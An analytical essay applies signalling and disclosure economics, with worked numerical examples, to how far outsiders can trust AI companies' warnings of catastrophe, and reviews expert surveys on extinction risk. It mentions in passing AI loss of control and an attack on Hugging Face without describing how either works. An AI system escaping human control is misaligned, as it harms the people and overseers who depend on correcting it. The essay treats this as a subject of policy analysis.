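How much a receiver learns from a sender depends on how far their interests agree. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes explain that a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can convey nothing useful. AI companies fall between these extremes, because their leaders share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also want customers, investors and favourable laws.

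Sobel and Crawford showed that a sender in this position reports only roughly what it knows. Suppose the danger from a model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the chief executive knows the value. The public takes precautions to match the average danger it infers from the executive's message. The executive wants precautions 10 points weaker than the danger warrants, because strict rules are expensive.

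If people believed exact figures, the executive would report 50 when the truth was 60. People would learn to correct for this, and the executive would lower the figure further, so exact figures would soon become uninformative. Two rough messages can still work, "moderate" for dangers below 70 and "grave" for those above. The public responds to "moderate" with precautions of 35 and to "grave" with precautions of 85. When the danger is exactly 70, the executive wants precautions of 60, which is 25 away from both, and so has no preference between the messages. The executive prefers to say "moderate" when the danger is below 70 and "grave" when it is above, and therefore has no reason to lie.

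With this difference in interests, no arrangement can reliably convey more than two levels of danger. If the difference were 25 points or more, the public would learn nothing.

Now suppose the executive wants 10 points more alarm than the danger warrants, perhaps because a frightening product attracts investors. The executive would say "grave" whenever the danger was above 30, so the average danger when listeners heard the word would be 65 instead of 85. People who accuse AI companies of hype think the companies gain from alarm, while others think they gain from playing the danger down. Listeners can't tell how much danger "grave" implies until they know which view is right.

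### Costly signals and a worked example

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how an action can be convincing when words are not. Employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can set the able ones apart even if they learned nothing useful. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, everyone would have the same reason to get one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

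Even a demanding act by an AI leader helps outsiders judge the leader's sincerity only if an insincere leader would find it harder to do than a sincere one. Giving up unvested shares meets this condition fairly well, but publishing a long essay doesn't, because a good writer can produce one without believing it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. An outsider first thinks a leader is as likely to be sincere as not. A sincere leader has a 90 percent chance of warning the public about extinction, and an insincere one has a 60 percent chance, because warnings also bring attention. The leader then makes a sacrifice that 30 percent of sincere leaders would make but only 5 percent of insincere ones would.

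| Evidence | Likely if sincere | Likely if insincere | Ratio | Odds of sincerity afterwards | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Public warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Costly act | 30% | 5% | 6 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Each row multiplies the previous odds by the ratio. The warning raises the probability that the leader is sincere by 10 percentage points, and the costly act raises it by another 30. Most sincere leaders in the example would never take the costly act, but it is still evidence of sincerity because insincere leaders are much less likely to take it.

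Giving nothing up is only weak evidence that a leader is insincere. If the leader warned the public but gave nothing up, the probability of sincerity would fall from 60 to 52.5 percent, because 70 percent of sincere leaders would also have given nothing up.

The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, so once we know whether the leader is sincere, the warning doesn't change the chance of the costly act. In practice it might. Insincere leaders who warn about extinction may be the ones trying to build a reputation for caution, which would make them more willing to do the costly act. If 15 percent of them would do it instead of 5, the ratio falls to 2 and the final probability is 75 percent, not 90. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies this kind of mixture, in which a sender combines free statements with a second message that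 is costly to falsify. When that cost is very small, the model comes close to pure cheap talk.

A leader can sincerely believe an estimate that is wrong. Even one who is 90 percent likely to be sincere may have overestimated or underestimated the danger by a factor of ten.

### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of such communication into two kinds. In models of cheap talk, people can lie freely. In models of verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed separately in 1981, people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Anthropic's prospectus falls somewhere between the two, because the company could have included a false statement but would have risked being sued for it.

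Under Grossman's and Milgrom's assumptions, outsiders can infer what a silent company has not disclosed. Suppose five developers have models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test of danger. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, people assume that each model scores the average, 30. The developers with 10 and 20 publish to show that their models are safer than that. The average of the remaining three is now 40, so the developer with 30 publishes too. The average of the last two is 45, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 50 stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

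This reasoning fails if publishing also harms the developer. Suppose publishing reveals trade secrets that a developer values as much as 12 points on the test. The developers with scores of 10 and 20 would still publish, but the one with 30 would not, because it would lose the equivalent of 12 points to improve its image by only 10. Three developers now stay silent. Outsiders who assume that each of them scored 40 are right on average but too harsh on the one with 30.

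In 1985, Ronald Dye described another exception, in which outsiders don't know whether a company has any information to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but each developer has only a 50 percent chance of having run the test. Developers that scored 40 or 50 can then stay silent and be mistaken for ones that never tested. Outsiders should expect a silent developer's model to score about 34, only slightly worse than the overall average of 30, which greatly benefits the developer that scored 50.

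Dye's exception applies to much of what happens inside AI companies. Between February 24 and late March 2026, the public didn't know that Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview, so it couldn't infer anything from the lack of a report on the model. Safety frameworks and laws make silence easier to interpret. Once a company has promised to run a test on every new model, outsiders can expect it to have a result, and they have more reason to be suspicious if it doesn't publish one.

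### A missing risk tier and a delayed training run

OpenAI left the risk tier it had promised for loss of control out of the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Neither of the usual excuses for withholding information fits well, because OpenAI should have known the tier after promising it, and publishing a single number would hardly help a rival or a hacker. The omission is therefore mildly bad news, though the staff who wrote the card may have believed that the company's older framework was enough.

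OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied is weak evidence that it had, because the company risked little by saying so. California can penalise a company for a false statement about compliance with its own framework, but a fine of $1 million would mean little to OpenAI. A dated internal record of the tier, confirmed by one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, would be much more convincing.

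Anthropic's delay of its next training run looks like a costly signal, but it is one only if the company had been ready to start in November. Suppose developers are so often behind schedule that 20 percent of insincere leaders would announce such a delay, rather than the 5 percent assumed in the worked example. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, and the probability that a leader who sends both signals is sincere falls from 90 percent to 69 percent.

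Anthropic has also not published the standard it wants to meet before it resumes. This is easier to excuse than OpenAI's omission, because Anthropic may still be working out the standard, and an exact list of security requirements might help an attacker find weaknesses. The excuse will be weaker once training starts, because by then someone at Anthropic will have decided that the company met the standard.

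### Researchers and forecasters outside the companies

Surveys can help show whether a warning is true, because most respondents have no shares in the company that issued it. They are not wholly disinterested, since many depend on AI for their careers. The surveys also ask about different things.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, out of 2,778 in the whole survey | Probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
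| University College London, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Probability by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| The same | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Probability by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Medians of 62%, 70% and 35% |

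The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Amodei's 25 percent and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10" are above the typical researcher's estimate but well within this range.

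Some insiders give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time span. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

In the London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), researchers named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) or misinformation (9 percent) more often than existential risk. Another 4 percent named alignment and control. Some 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These results don't contradict the other survey, because people can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation,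 which they can already see happening.

Each team has criticised the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues think it was a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 15 percent of those contacted took part, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. She puts the London team's response rate at only 4 percent, counting just the people whose answers the team used, while the team gives 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started its survey.

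The matching medians are good evidence that worried researchers did not distort the result by answering in greater numbers. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may just be what many people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the newest survey and the most useful for a comparison with company leaders, because it gives dates and conditions. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Assuming the risk grows evenly between those dates, that is about 2 percent by 2036. Hubinger's estimate for the same decade is at least five times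 as high, and it is for the death of everyone.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the experts' estimate for 2100 falls to 2 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close. But the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent for the first year. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, within ten months, as Live Science reported in September 2026. This gives some reason to take the experts' estimates that assume rapid progress more seriously than those that assume slow progress,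 though one result can't show that the panel is wrong about catastrophe.

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, have been much less worried about extinction. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause it by 2100, compared with 3 percent among AI experts. But they gave a smaller disaster by 2050 a higher chance than the experts in the 2026 survey did. That question's threshold of 50 deaths resembles the one in California's law, although its damage threshold is 100 times higher. Outside forecasters therefore expect a disaster of roughly the size regulators worry about, and mostly doubt that AI will kill everyone.

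Researchers may have become more worried during 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a September survey in which a majority of national security professionals thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the September survey.

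AI models' answers are not independent evidence of the risk. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, including earlier surveys. Someone who asks several chatbots may therefore think that experts agree far more than they do.

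### Acting on a warning with little evidence behind it

The best argument for heeding the warnings works even for a legislator who distrusts the companies and is unsure whether Amodei is sincere. Suppose the legislator ignores every estimate from people with shares in an AI company and uses only the 2026 expert panel. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median estimate still implies a 1 percent chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. That is an expected toll of about 8 million deaths, enough to justify a lot of spending on prevention.

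Thin disclosure is also a poor reason to wait, because if the warnings are right, there may be no second chance to act on them. Some of the missing evidence, such as the cryptographic methods, would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders could have trouble telling a real danger from an exaggerated one. People inside the companies see new models months before anyone else, and their warnings about the speed of progress have held up better than most outside forecasts. Many precautions, such as incident reports and outside evaluators, would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were tiny.

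The best argument for discounting these warnings is that they contain little independent evidence. Suppose an expert is 1.5 times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. Warnings from five experts who reached their views independently would multiply the odds of danger by about 7.6. If four of them had adopted the view from the first, the five warnings together would multiply the odds by only 1.5. People at the leading AI companies read the same essays, move between the same employers and know one another's estimates, so the 1,171 signatures on a letter provide much less evidence than 1,171 independent judgements would.

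The calculation of average deaths also has a weakness. It gives a large number for any danger that could kill hundreds of millions, however speculative, as long as somebody puts the chance at 1 percent. There is no record of similar events to show whether the chance is 1 percent or one in a million. Anyone who accepted every argument of this form would have to spend without limit on whichever danger people imagined to be the worst, even without evidence that it was likely.

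A government also can't work out what to do from a warning without evidence. Amodei, who fears a catastrophe, proposes limits on the speed of development and continues to build more powerful models, while others who share his fear want research to stop. To choose between these positions, a government needs to know how models fail, how often, and whether safeguards catch the failures. The companies hold most of that information, and they are also proposing the remedies. Cotra's argument for publishing evidence as well as an evaluator's verdict is strongest here. Until companies publish that evidence, a sceptical legislator can reasonably set aside their percentages and base new rules on what outsiders have been able to examine, such as the logs and transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.
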